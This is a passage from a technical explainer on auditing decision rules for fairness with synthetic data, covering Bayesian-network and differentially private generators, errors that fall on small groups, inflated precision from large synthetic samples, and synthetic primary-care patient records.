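- *Independence given overlap* uses $P(O)\,P(X \mid O)\,P(S \mid O)$, where $P(O)$ is the average of the shares in the two tables.
- *Marginal preservation* keeps the internal table as it is and draws each person's protected attribute from $P(S \mid O)$.
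- *Latent naive Bayes* supposes that everyone belongs to one of several hidden types, and that all attributes are independent within a type. A program alternates between guessing the types and re-estimating the probabilities until the numbers settle.

The methods "independence given overlap" and "marginal preservation" differ only in the shares they use for $O$. In this experiment both tables describe the same people, so the shares are equal and the two methods are identical. Their published errors still differ by up to 0.018 in the ratio of favourable rates, which is a rough indication of how much of any result is due to chance.

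Three methods, each applied to six pairs of tables, produced 18 synthetic files. Ramineni and colleagues trained a decision tree on the internal table and ran it on the synthetic files and the real test set. They compared the results on three measures, including the ratio of favourable rates and the average odds difference, which is the mean of the group differences in true and false positive rates. The table shows how far the synthetic figures were from the real ones. Its last two columns cover CTGAN, which learned from complete records, and a generator that draws every attribute independently.

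| File and attribute | Average odds error, rebuilt files | Ratio error, rebuilt files | Ratio error, CTGAN | Ratio error, independent attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.010–0.069 | 0.002–0.162 | 0.048 | 0.669 |
| Adult, race | 0.003–0.013 | 0.063–0.144 | 0.003 | 0.390 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.009–0.040 | 0.016–0.079 | 0.351 | 0.138 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.000–0.039 | 0.000–0.057 | 0.212 | 0.211 |
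| German Credit, sex | 0.005–0.048 | 0.015–0.068 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| German Credit, age | 0.106–0.150 | 0.170–0.218 | 0.199 | 0.195 |

When all attributes are independent, any rule has a ratio close to 1, so the last column shows roughly how far the real ratio is from 1. For women in Adult, the real ratio must be about 0.33. The two equivalent methods came within 0.05 of it, and latent naive Bayes missed by about 0.16. For race it is about 0.61, and the rebuilt files were off by between a sixth and a third of the distance from the real ratio to 1, or slightly more.

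The results for age in German Credit are the worst. In the figures Ramineni and colleagues report, two of the six rebuilt files had a larger ratio error than the generator with independent attributes, and three had a larger average odds error. These figures don't support their claim that the rebuilt files still outperform the baselines there. The errors are about as large as the whole disparity. The simplest explanation is that the rule had a ratio of about 0.80 on real people, at the four-fifths threshold, and close to 1 on the rebuilt records. The real test set has only 300 people, about 57 of them aged 25 or under, so the real ratio is uncertain by perhaps 0.1.

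The best results, for race in COMPAS, came from sharing the general risk score, which is another program's prediction of reoffending and does not appear in any census. More generally, the experiment was easier than the bank's problem because a bank's customers are not the same people as those in a census table.

### What the shared attribute can carry

A short derivation explains much of this pattern. Independence given overlap assumes that $P(x \mid s, o) = P(x \mid o)$. Suppose the decision rule uses only $X$ and $O$. Among people with the same value of $O$, its favourable rate for group $s$ is then

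$$P(\hat{Y}=+ \mid s, o) = \sum_x P(\hat{Y}=+ \mid x, o)\,P(x \mid s, o) = \sum_x P(\hat{Y}=+ \mid x, o)\,P(x \mid o) = r(o)$$

The group has dropped out, so within each value of $O$ the rule always treats the groups equally. The earlier sum over categories then gives the whole decision gap on the rebuilt records:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_o \big[P(o \mid \bar{g}) - P(o \mid g)\big]\, r(o)$$

The test can therefore find only disparity that runs through the shared attribute. It also doesn't need synthetic records. The bank can calculate $r(o)$, its approval rate in each occupation, from its own file, and the census supplies each group's share of each occupation. Multiplying the two and summing over occupations gives the same answer as generating a million records, without the sampling error.

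A hypothetical lender approves anyone with enough savings. The population has two racial groups of equal size, and in each group half the people have salaried jobs and half do casual work.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried people with enough savings | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Casual workers with enough savings | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Approved, real population | 65% | 25% | 45% |
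| Approved, rebuilt records | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The lender's file has no race data, so it shows only the last column. In the census, both groups have the same occupations. If savings and race are assumed to be independent given the variables that the two sources share, a salaried person of either race has a 60% chance of having enough savings, and the decision gap falls from 0.40 to zero in the synthetic data. The rule therefore passes with a ratio of 1, even though it puts the minority at a 40-point disadvantage within each occupation.

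The test can even show an advantage for the wrong group. If 60% of the minority and 40% of the majority have salaried jobs, with the same savings rates as before, the lender actually approves 62% of the majority and 28% of the minority. In the rebuilt records, the approval rates are 43% for the majority and 47% for the minority.

This limit is consistent with the contrast between sex and race in Adult. Marriage is strongly linked to both sex and income in that file, so it accounts for most of the gap between men and women. It probably accounts for less of the gap between white and non-white people, some of which comes through education and occupation. Latent naive Bayes can produce a link between race and savings within an occupation, but the two tables contain no evidence about that link, so its strength comes from the assumption about hidden types.

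### Bounds instead of a single figure

In August 2025, Ramineni and colleagues published a follow-up that drops these assumptions and reports the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure across all populations consistent with the two tables. In the lender example, 60% of salaried people have enough savings and half of the salaried people belong to the minority. The share of the minority's salaried people with enough savings can therefore be anywhere from 20%, if all the majority's salaried people have enough, to 100%. For the minority's casual workers, the share can be anywhere from 0 to 60%. This puts the lender's approval rate for the minority between 10% and 80%, and the decision gap between −0.70 and 0.70. The real gap of 0.40 lies inside that range, but the range includes both positive and negative values, so it doesn't show which group the rule favours.

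Wide ranges were also common in their simulations. They generated 1,000 random populations, each with three yes-or-no attributes and a random decision rule, and made 25 pairs of tables for each. In 24 of the 25 pairs, they distorted the tables so that the two might not match on the shared attribute. The range contained the true value in all 25,000 cases, but its average width was 0.569 for the decision gap and 1.828 for the ratio.

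Ramineni and colleagues also propose the average over all consistent populations as an estimate, because its mean error for the decision gap was only −0.002. But the standard deviation of that error was 0.151, so in a single case the estimate could easily be off by more than the gaps testers usually look for. One would also expect a mean error near zero when the true populations are random and favour neither group.

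Bounds can still show that a rule fails a fairness test. When the researchers reduced Adult to capital gains, marital status and sex, every population consistent with the two tables had a ratio below 0.8. A tester could therefore report that this rule fails the four-fifths test without assuming anything about how sex relates to capital gains. To find the range, the researchers tried 100 values for each of two unknown probabilities. With two more attributes, there would be 18 unknowns and 10³⁶ combinations. The decision gap doesn't require this search. The census table fixes the size of each group, so the gap is a linear function of the unknown probabilities, and linear programming can find its extremes directly.

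### Private synthetic data with the protected attribute included

Sometimes the owner of the records has data on the protected attribute but is not allowed to share the file. The owner can release differentially private synthetic records instead. The generator can then learn the link between group and outcome directly, though with noise added for privacy.

Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness*, compared eight private generators on Adult and COMPAS. They trained logistic regressions on each generator's records and measured the decision gap twice, on real people and on synthetic ones. These are some of the results for Adult at an ε of 5:

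| Training data | Outcome gap in those data | Decision gap, real test records | Decision gap, synthetic test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.194 | 0.189 | – |
| AIM | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| MWEM PGM | 0.187 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| MST | 0.174 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| PrivBayes | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| PATE-GAN | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Pereira and colleagues rank AIM best for preserving fairness measurements and MWEM PGM second. Both fit an undirected graph to noisy tables. PATE-GAN, a neural generator, got a perfect fairness score only because the classifier predicted a low income for nearly everyone. In the PrivBayes data, 25.9% of women have a high income, compared with 10.9% in the real data. Such an error is expected when noise makes the rows of a table more alike.

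In every row of synthetic data, the last two columns are close, but that doesn't make all these generators suitable for auditing. Each classifier was trained on records from the generator under test, so the PrivBayes classifier had lost most of the gap before testing. The experiment doesn't show whether PrivBayes records would reveal the gap of 0.189 in a rule trained on real people's records, such as a bank's existing rule. On COMPAS, the two measurements differed more. With PrivBayes, the size of the gap fell from 0.211 on real defendants to 0.153 on synthetic ones, and with MST it fell from 0.182 to 0.101. With AIM, the difference was about 0.003.

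A study from April 2025 comes closer to a real audit. Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, propose that an auditor who receives confidential records should generate synthetic ones at once, delete the originals, and test all future models on the synthetic file. They took five models that programmers had already tuned on real data, and generated 100 synthetic sets per file with MST's basic method at an ε of 1. The decision gaps between men and women were:

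| File and model | Real records | Synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.193 | 0.011 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.172 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.131 | 0.081 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Yuan and Wang conclude that synthetic data are a good approximation because the difference between real and synthetic figures, averaged over six fairness measures, was below 0.1 for every model. That standard is too easy to meet because many of the real figures were small. A method that reported zero for every measure would also have passed in four of the five cases. For the random forest on Adult, such a method would have had an average difference of 0.092, compared with 0.078 for the synthetic records. An auditor who had only the synthetic records would have cleared a model that predicts a high income far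 more often for men than for women.

MST chooses the few links in its tree without regard to the audit. Yuan and Wang report that the synthetic records became more accurate when they added a link between the protected attribute and the outcome. This is the same remedy as forcing an arrow into a Bayesian network. Before deleting the real file, an auditor could also run a few known models on the real and synthetic records and check that the fairness gaps match.

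Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) reach the most negative conclusion in *Access Denied*. They trained classifiers on real data to predict reoffending in Georgia and public health insurance in New York, then compared audits on real and synthetic records. Audits on PrivBayes records suggested parity regardless of the true disparity. Audits on records from CTGAN and two other generators showed some difference between mild and severe disparity but understated both. At most 8% of the estimates from CTGAN, PrivBayes and a related neural generator fell inside the 95% interval from the full real audit when the disparity was mild, and fewer than 1% did when it was severe. About two thirds of the estimates fell inside that interval when the auditor instead received a random 30% of the real records.

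The severe cases were unusually hard for a generator because Zaccour and colleagues reassigned 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group. Group membership then depended on everything the classifier used. The failures in the mild cases, where they left group membership unchanged, are therefore more informative about ordinary audits. Their advice never to replace real data with synthetic data in fairness audits goes further than their experiment, which did not include AIM or MWEM PGM. Their results do not contradict the good results for AIM, although AIM was not tested in any of the three studies on a rule trained on real people's data.

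An auditor who needs only the standard group measures has a simpler option. The owner counts correct and incorrect predictions for each group, adds noise and releases only the noisy counts. With 1,000 people, an ε of 0.5 was enough to make a mistaken conclusion very unlikely, and the noise changes each count by an average of two people. This method uses the whole privacy budget on the few numbers the audit needs, whereas a synthetic file has to spread it over every relationship in the data. However, the auditor can't use the counts to test another rule or investigate where the disparity comes from.

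### Why good fidelity scores can miss a wrong gap

Most papers on synthetic data report general measures of fidelity, and Ramineni and colleagues used several. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, so it is zero for identical distributions. The single-column score is 1 minus this distance, averaged over all columns. Contingency similarity applies the same calculation to pairs of columns. The discriminator measure is the accuracy of a classifier trained to distinguish real records from synthetic ones, where 50% is no better than chance. The rebuilt Adult files scored about 0.99 for single columns and 0.97 to 0.98 for pairs, and discriminator accuracy was 59% to 66%.

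These scores give the relationship that matters to a fairness tester very little weight. Suppose a synthetic file gets everything right except that it removes an outcome gap of size $\Delta$ between two groups, the smaller of which has a share $\pi$ of the people. Each of the four cells in the table of group and outcome is then wrong by $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta$, and the total variation distance for that pair is

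$$2\pi(1-\pi)\Delta$$

Non-white people make up 14% of the Adult file. Removing a 10-point gap between them and white people lowers the similarity for the affected pair of attributes from 1 to 0.976. The file's 13 attributes form 78 pairs, so the average falls by only 0.0003. Similarly, the generator with independent attributes had a contingency similarity of 0.895 on Adult, even though its ratio for women was off by 0.669.

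Checking the table of group and outcome separately is better, but still not enough. Ramineni and colleagues did so with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions match. For race in Adult, the rebuilt files had a divergence of 0.002, which sounds excellent until one notices that independent attributes had only 0.005. CTGAN had a much worse 0.132, yet its ratio for race was the closest to the real one. (That may be partly luck, since its ratio for sex was off by 0.048.)

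The same synthetic records can give the right decision gap for one rule and the wrong gap for another. The gap depends on how the groups differ in the combination of attributes that a rule uses, and two rules can use very different combinations. The decision is not a column in the file, so the fidelity score is the same whichever rule is tested. In the lender example, the only error in the rebuilt records is the missing link between race and savings within occupations. A rule that uses occupation alone gets the right gap from these records, but a rule that uses savings gets a gap of zero. Errors in small groups make the problem worse because they have little effect on an average fidelity score.

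### Matching a label does not make it valid

A fairness measurement can be identical on synthetic and real records and still be wrong, because the real records may be inaccurate. In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 released prisoners, of whom 400 reoffend. The police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first group and three quarters in the second, so the records show 200 and 300 rearrests. A program that predicts these rearrests perfectly makes no errors on the real records or on an exact synthetic copy, so the measured error rates are equal for both groups. Yet the program misses 50% of the actual reoffenders in the first group and 25% in the second.

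An experiment by Pereira and colleagues, run for a different purpose, shows that the accuracy of a synthetic copy doesn't indicate whether the recorded outcomes are correct. They made a second version of COMPAS by massaging its recorded outcomes. The recorded reoffending rate is 50.4% for Black defendants and 40.2% for white defendants in the original file, and 45.4% and 49.3% in the altered file. The defendants and their other attributes are the same in both files, so at least one set of outcomes must be wrong for many people. AIM reproduced the rates in both files to within 0.3 percentage points.

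Zaccour and colleagues chose the decision gap for their reoffending example because it doesn't depend on recorded outcomes, citing historical racial bias in rearrests. If a rule learned from biased labels, a tester can still use the decision gap to see that it flags one group more often, but not to tell how much of the difference reflects behaviour and how much reflects policing. To separate the two, the tester needs a measure of the outcome that doesn't depend on the police, such as a survey in which people report their own offences.

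## Errors that fall more heavily on small groups

Errors in a small group barely affect an average fidelity score, so a tester has to check each group separately. Andrey and colleagues measure how much quality each group loses when synthetic records replace real ones, such as how much less accurately a classifier ranks Black men after training on synthetic data. They say a generator has "disparate impact", a term borrowed from law, if the losses of any two groups differ by more than a chosen tolerance. They treat the real records as correct, so a generator that perfectly copies a discriminatory file meets their standard.

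### Four populations with a known structure

In real data, a small group often differs from the majority in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a generator serves it badly. Andrey and colleagues therefore built artificial populations of two groups, A and B, with six yes-or-no attributes including group membership. They changed the size of group A, the complexity of its graph, or both:

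| Setting | Group A's share of records | Most parents any attribute needs, group A | Same, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Fewer records | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| More complex | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 10% | 3 | 2 |

They drew ten sets of random probabilities, adapted each to all four settings, and generated 40,000 records from every resulting population. They then compared each group's synthetic records with its original ones.

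When group A had only 4,000 of the 40,000 records, every generator reproduced it less accurately than group B. This was true even of PrivBayes at an ε of 100, where the privacy noise is negligible, although the difference there never exceeded one percentage point. When the groups were equal in size but group A had the more complex graph, group A was at a disadvantage under the generators that could not represent that graph: MST, which allows only a tree, and GreedyBayes with at most two parents per variable. When group A was smaller and also had the more complex graph, the two disadvantages added up.

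Without privacy noise, AIM's errors were about equal across groups in the base and more complex settings, so it could represent group A's structure. But its errors were more uneven when group A was both small and complex than when it was only small. Andrey and colleagues suggest that AIM selected a structure that suited the majority and was too simple for group A.

A calculation with the BIC score from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose a file has 10,000 borrowers, including 1,000 from a minority, and half of each group have a guarantor. In the majority, 60% repay with or without a guarantor. In the minority, 55% repay with one and 45% without. If repayment already has an arrow from race, adding one from guarantor improves the fit by 0.005 per minority borrower and by nothing for the majority, which gives a total of 5.0. The arrow adds one free probability for each group, so the penalty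 is 2 × ½ ln 10,000 = 9.2, and the search leaves the arrow out. In a network learned from the minority alone, the improvement is the same but the penalty is only ½ ln 1,000 = 3.5, so the search keeps the arrow. AIM uses a different score, but any score that sums over people gives little weight to a pattern found in a tenth of them.

Privacy noise also made AIM's errors uneven in the more complex setting at an ε of 1, probably because the noise disturbed its choice of structure. With a weaker privacy guarantee, at an ε of 10 or 100, AIM stopped early on these small artificial files and produced worse records than at an ε of 1.

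### Black and white people in census survey data

The nearly 490,000 American Community Survey records mentioned earlier come from the five most populous states and include about ten times as many white people as Black people. Andrey and colleagues trained each generator on 80% of the records, drew 500,000 synthetic records, and repeated this for ten random splits. The next table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between real and synthetic cross-tabulations of two attributes. A distance of 15.6 for Black men means that 15.6% of the synthetic Black men would have to move to a different cell for a typical cross-tabulation to match the real one.

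| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyBayes, two parents | 5.7 | 5.1 | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| GreedyBayes, four parents | 3.3 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 14.1 | 13.3 |
| AIM, ε = 10 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| MST, no noise | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |

Even with four parents, the errors for Black people were about three times as large as those for white people. Sampling error can explain only a small part of this, since the training data contained roughly 18,000 Black men. Missing links to race are a more likely cause. If nothing in the graph connects an attribute to race, the generator gives everyone the average for the whole population, which is close to the white average. Suppose 60% of white people and 40% of Black people have some attribute. With ten white people for every Black person, the average is 58.2%,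 so the synthetic rate is wrong by 1.8 points for white people and by 18.2 points for Black people. In general, if a minority with share $\pi$ differs from the majority by $\Delta$, the errors are

$$\text{majority: } \pi\Delta \qquad\qquad \text{minority: } (1-\pi)\Delta$$

The same pattern holds for attributes taken one at a time. With GreedyBayes and two parents, the average distance was 2.2 points for white men and 9.2 points for Black men.

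In this example, a lender that approves everyone with the attribute would have a decision gap of 20 points among real applicants and none among synthetic ones.

### A separate network for each group

One remedy is to learn a separate network for each group. Andrey and colleagues split the file into four groups by race and sex, train a generator on each, and combine the results in the original proportions. This prevents the groups from ending up with the same distribution merely because the search left out a link to race or sex. The method spends 1% of the privacy budget on counting the groups. Each generator can use the full remaining 99% without weakening the privacy guarantee, because each person appears in only one group. At an ε of 1, the noise shifts each group count by an average of 100 people, which is harmless for a group of 18,000 but could reduce a group's count to zero in a file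 of 1,000.

The next table shows the results for Black men. The last two columns show how much AUROC, a measure of ranking quality, a classifier loses when it learns from synthetic instead of real records. All figures are in points out of 100.

| Generator | Distance, one model | Distance, model per group | AUROC loss, one model | AUROC loss, model per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyBayes, two parents | 15.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
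| GreedyBayes, four parents | 10.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| AIM, ε = 10 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AIM, ε = 1 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1 | 16.1 | 10.8 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| MST, no noise | 16.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 16.2 |

Separate models made the two-attribute tables more accurate in every row, but in four of the six rows the classifier became worse at ranking Black men. With MST, the distance more than halved while the classifier's loss doubled. Andrey and colleagues suspect that separate models miss some relationships that help predict income, which a model of the whole population captures better. A tree can include only a few links, and the strongest ones within a group may not involve income. Anyone who wants synthetic records for training a classifier therefore needs to test classifiers too, because separate models look better when judged by the distances alone.

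Using separate models can also backfire when privacy is strong. The noise in a table cell is the same size for a small group as for a large one, so it distorts the small group's counts more. Noise of 10 people changes a count of 3,600 by 0.3% and a count of 400 by 2.5%. Andrey and colleagues conclude that separate models do worse at an ε of 1. Their figures for Black men support this for all three private generators when the test is a classifier. For fidelity, the figures support it only for AIM and MST, and clearly only in tables of three or four attributes. With separate models, the average distance for AIM's three-attribute tables rose from 16.7 to 17.9 points, but PrivBayes improved on tables of every size.

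Separate networks also reproduce every chance difference between groups. If 20% of people in both groups would repay, but the file has 2,000 people from one and 200 from the other, the gap between their recorded repayment rates has a standard error of three percentage points. A single network that correctly left out the arrow from group to repayment would show no gap.

### Privacy noise and the size of groups

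Earlier research looked mainly at privacy noise. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, compared PrivBayes with two private neural generators, DP-WGAN and PATE-GAN, on Adult and on hospital records from Texas. They removed records until one sex made up between 1% and 50% of the file, with favourable and unfavourable outcomes equally common in both sexes. At each level of privacy they trained ten generators and drew ten files from each. (They also found and fixed a bug in DataSynthesizer's code that had violated its privacy guarantee.)

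PrivBayes made the groups more equal in size, which Ganev and colleagues call a Robin Hood effect, while PATE-GAN made them less equal, which they call a Matthew effect. Except at an ε of 0.01, PATE-GAN generated hardly any records of the smaller sex when it made up less than 10% of Adult or less than 25% of the Texas file.

PrivBayes enlarges small groups because it adds random noise to counts and resets any negative results to zero. If the noise changes counts by an average of 10 people, up or down, each empty cell gains five people on average. Suppose a table has 100 cells for each of two groups. A group of 10,000 people might leave 20 of its cells empty and gain about 100 people, while a group of 100 might leave 80 empty and gain about 400. The small group's share rises from 1% to nearly 5%, and most of its synthetic members have combinations of attributes that nobody in the real group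 had.

Classifiers trained on the synthetic records lost more accuracy on the smaller group than on the larger one, whether the generator had enlarged or shrunk the smaller group. The loss grew as the privacy guarantee became stronger and the groups more unequal. Ganev and colleagues had removed any link between sex and the outcome from the real data, but PATE-GAN created one at an ε of 0.1 or less. An auditor with only those synthetic records would have found an outcome gap that was not in the real data.

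Later studies compared other generators. According to Angelozzi and Arcolezi, one tested four private generators and found that most made classifiers less fair, though MST did better than the neural ones. Another found that generators such as MST, which fit noisy tables of counts, tend to preserve accuracy within groups. The census results show that noise is often not the main cause of errors for a small group. With a single AIM model, the average distance for Black men was 8.6 points at an ε of 1 and 12.0 with no noise, so relaxing the privacy guarantee alone would not have helped them.

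### False precision from large synthetic samples

Suppose a bank's file has only 200 people from a minority, and 40 of them, or 20%, have the favourable outcome. The standard error of that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} = 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 14.5% and 25.5%. A tester now generates 20,000 synthetic members of the group. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.28 points, and the interval shrinks to 19.4–20.6%. If the majority's rate is 24%, the gap of four points appears to be 14 standard errors wide. With the real records it is about 1.4, which is weak evidence of any difference.

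Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove that the extra records add nothing. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity $\theta$. For the rate in this example it is 200/0.16 = 1,250, and one divided by its square root is the standard error of 0.028. If $X$ is the real sample and $S$ the synthetic one, then

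$$I_{X,S}(\theta) = I_X(\theta), \qquad I_S(\theta) \le I_X(\theta)$$

The generator's only information about the population comes from the real records. Given those records, the probability of any particular synthetic file does not depend on $\theta$, so adding the synthetic records multiplies the likelihood by a constant and gives no further information about $\theta$. Dale and colleagues compare adding synthetic records to repeatedly drawing records from an existing sample, which cannot make the original estimate more precise.

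A generator can still improve an estimate for a small group by using patterns from the rest of the data, as in the experiment by van Breugel's team. For example, a network with no arrow from race to repayment estimates the minority's rate partly from everyone else's records. This makes the estimate more precise, but systematically wrong if the groups really differ.

An experiment on intensive care records seems to contradict the theorem. In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) divided patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity. For each group, they treated 80% of the real records as the truth and the other 20% as a small test set. Synthetic patients from a neural generator gave a more accurate estimate of a classifier's AUROC than the small test set did in 72–84% of groups. But the generator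 had learned from all of these records, including the 80% that served as the truth. A hospital with that many patients in a group could test the classifier on them directly, and one with only the small test set could not train such a generator.

### Correcting the standard error

Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2014), in *Practical data synthesis for large samples*, derived standard errors for a single synthetic file. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, give the correction as

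$$\text{corrected error} = \text{usual error} \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{m}{n}}$$

where $m$ is the number of synthetic records and $n$ the number of real ones. In the bank example, the factor is √101, or about 10, which turns 0.28 back into 2.8 points. With only 200 synthetic records, the factor is √2 and the corrected error is 4.0 points, so a small synthetic sample is less precise than the real one. For a group's rate, $n$ has to be the number of real people in the group. If the tester used the bank's whole file of, say, 10,000 people, the corrected error would be only 0.49 points.

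Decruyenaere and colleagues tested the correction on artificial medical data with five attributes, using Bayesian networks and other generators. Without the correction, tests of a true statement about patients' average age rejected the statement far more often than the intended 5% of the time. The correction brought the rate close to 5% for Bayesian networks but left it too high for neural generators. In a separate test on Adult, intervals computed from CTGAN records were meant to contain the true average age 95% of the time, but did so 12% of the time before the correction and 13% after it.

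The correction does not remove bias. Even with 5,000 real records, the network whose graph the researchers specified understated the effect of a therapy on death by 55%. They attribute this error to the probability table for death, which divided patients by age bin, disease stage and therapy. A tester studying the effect of sex on an outcome with many other parents in the graph could have the same problem.

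Privacy noise requires even wider intervals. *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families* (2026) reports that intervals calculated as if private synthetic records were real contained the true value between 1.4% and 84.4% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The lowest rate occurred with 500 records and an ε of 0.1. In *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Räisä and Kaski (2022) include the noise in the statistical model and generate several synthetic files that reflect what the real data might have been. They then combine the uncertainty within each file with the variation between files, so their intervals widen as privacy gets stronger.

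### Relearning the network on resampled records

Someone who has the real file can measure the uncertainty more directly with the bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new sample from the population:

1. Draw as many records from the real file as it contains, at random and with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
2. Learn a new network from these records, including its arrows.
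3. Generate a large synthetic file and calculate the gap.
4. Repeat this perhaps 500 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

In the bank example, an average of 40 minority members have the favourable outcome in each resample, and this number varies by about six between resamples. The synthetic rates therefore vary by about 2.8 percentage points between networks, however many records each network generates.

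Relearning the arrows matters because the search may keep an important arrow only by chance. In the earlier file of 1,000 people, with a 10-point gap between men and women, the search keeps the arrow from sex to the outcome if the recorded gap is at least 8.3 points. The gap would fall below that in about 145 of 500 resamples. If the file has no proxies for sex, the networks learned from those resamples show no gap, and the 95% range across all 500 runs from 0 to about 16 points. A tester who learned one network and drew a million records from it would report a gap of almost exactly 10 points.

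*Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks* (2013) uses the bootstrap to judge how much confidence to place in parts of a learned graph. In tests on data from a known network, features that appeared in most of the resampled graphs were usually real. It is less safe to conclude that a weak gap between groups doesn't exist because its arrow rarely appears, since a search that nearly always drops the arrow will drop it from nearly every resample too.

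The bootstrap also fails for empty cells. If none of 20 wives with little schooling had a high income, none will in any resample, so the bootstrap range for their rate of high income contains only zero. But if the true rate were 14%, a sample of 20 would include no wives with high incomes about one time in twenty. Smoothing, or a standard formula for small counts, gives a more realistic upper limit.

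An auditor who receives only synthetic records can't resample the real ones. The data owner could calculate the ranges before releasing the file, but under differential privacy each relearned network uses part of the privacy budget. Publishing the approximate number of real people in each group uses much less of it and at least lets the auditor apply the correction. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026), a review, still lists a general method for handling this kind of uncertainty as an open problem.

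### Groups defined by two attributes

All these difficulties grow when a tester combines protected attributes. In a file of 10,000 people where 10% belong to a minority, half are women and 20% are over 60, only about 100 are minority women over 60 if the three attributes are unrelated. A 20% rate estimated from that group has a standard error of four percentage points.

Synthetic data can also match the real data on each attribute separately but not on combinations of attributes. In *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021) examined published synthetic data from a neural generator. They compared a group's odds in the synthetic data (the share of people in the group divided by the share outside it) with its odds in the real data. The synthetic records from the American Time Use Survey had about the right share of each sex and each age group, but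 too few women aged 75 or older and too many men aged 25 to 34.

In a Bayesian network, the search for arrows can cause a similar failure in the outcomes. Consider four groups of equal size with these favourable rates:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Black | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Neither race nor sex alone predicts the outcome. Hill climbing from an empty graph tests one arrow at a time, and it adds neither the arrow from race nor the one from sex because neither improves the fit by itself. Every synthetic group then has a rate of 50%, and the 20-point gap between Black men and Black women disappears. Real data are rarely this symmetrical, but a gap confined to one combination always looks weaker when the search considers each attribute separately. GreedyBayes can detect such a gap because it considers pairs of parents together.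 A tester can also combine race and sex into one attribute with four values before learning the network, so that a single arrow can represent all four rates.

With more groups, the largest gap between any two of them also grows by chance. Ganev and colleagues obtained 16 groups by age, sex and race in one version of Adult, after dropping those with fewer than 25 members. If each of 16 groups had 200 real people and a true rate of 20%, the highest and lowest recorded rates would still differ by about 10 percentage points on average. If a network reproduced the recorded rates with 20,000 synthetic people per group, that difference would look certain. To guard against this, a tester can choose in advance which groups to compare, or shuffle the outcomes among the groups and calculate the largest gap in each bootstrap resample of the shuffled file.

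Giving small groups their own detailed tables also increases privacy risk. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that attacks on synthetic data succeed most often where the generator has fitted individual records too closely, which happens disproportionately in underrepresented groups. The older minority women in the example would therefore get either a less accurate description or less privacy protection than everyone else.

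## Use by health researchers, employers and auditors

### Synthetic patients from British primary care

Companies need patient records to test software that predicts disease, but privacy law limits their access to real ones. In *Generating high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software*, Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2020) learned a Bayesian network from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a research service that collects records from general practices and that the British medicines regulator co-sponsors. Their extract covered 122,328 patients and 23 attributes relevant to heart attacks and strokes, such as age, ethnicity, smoking and blood pressure.

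They chose a Bayesian network partly because medical experts can inspect its arrows. Most of the strongest links matched medical knowledge, such as the one between smoking and severe mental illness. But the network also linked a patient's region to impotence, and showed no clear link between systolic blood pressure and treatment for high blood pressure. The only ethnicity link they discuss is with body mass index. They don't report whether the synthetic records reproduce differences in heart disease between ethnic groups, which a fairness tester would need to know.

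Many values were missing, including the cholesterol ratio for 88% of patients, so deleting every incomplete record would have left at most 12% of patients. Those patients would also have been unusual, because doctors probably measure cholesterol mainly in people they are worried about. Deleting incomplete records visibly changed the age distribution.

Tucker and colleagues made "missing" an extra value of each categorical attribute and gave each numerical attribute an extra yes-or-no parent for whether its value is missing, so the generator produces gaps as well as values. In another version, they added hidden variables to represent unrecorded influences. FCI, a search algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, placed six of these. One has arrows to kidney disease, type 2 diabetes, and stroke or heart attack. Another has arrows to gender and impotence. A hidden cause of gender makes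 little sense, but the variable may still help the network match the data.

The version with hidden variables came closest to the real distribution of body mass index, but it generated far fewer missing values than the real file contains. A program that handles missing cholesterol readings badly would therefore look better on these synthetic patients than on real ones. If doctors test one ethnic group less often than another, the synthetic data would also hide part of that group's disadvantage.

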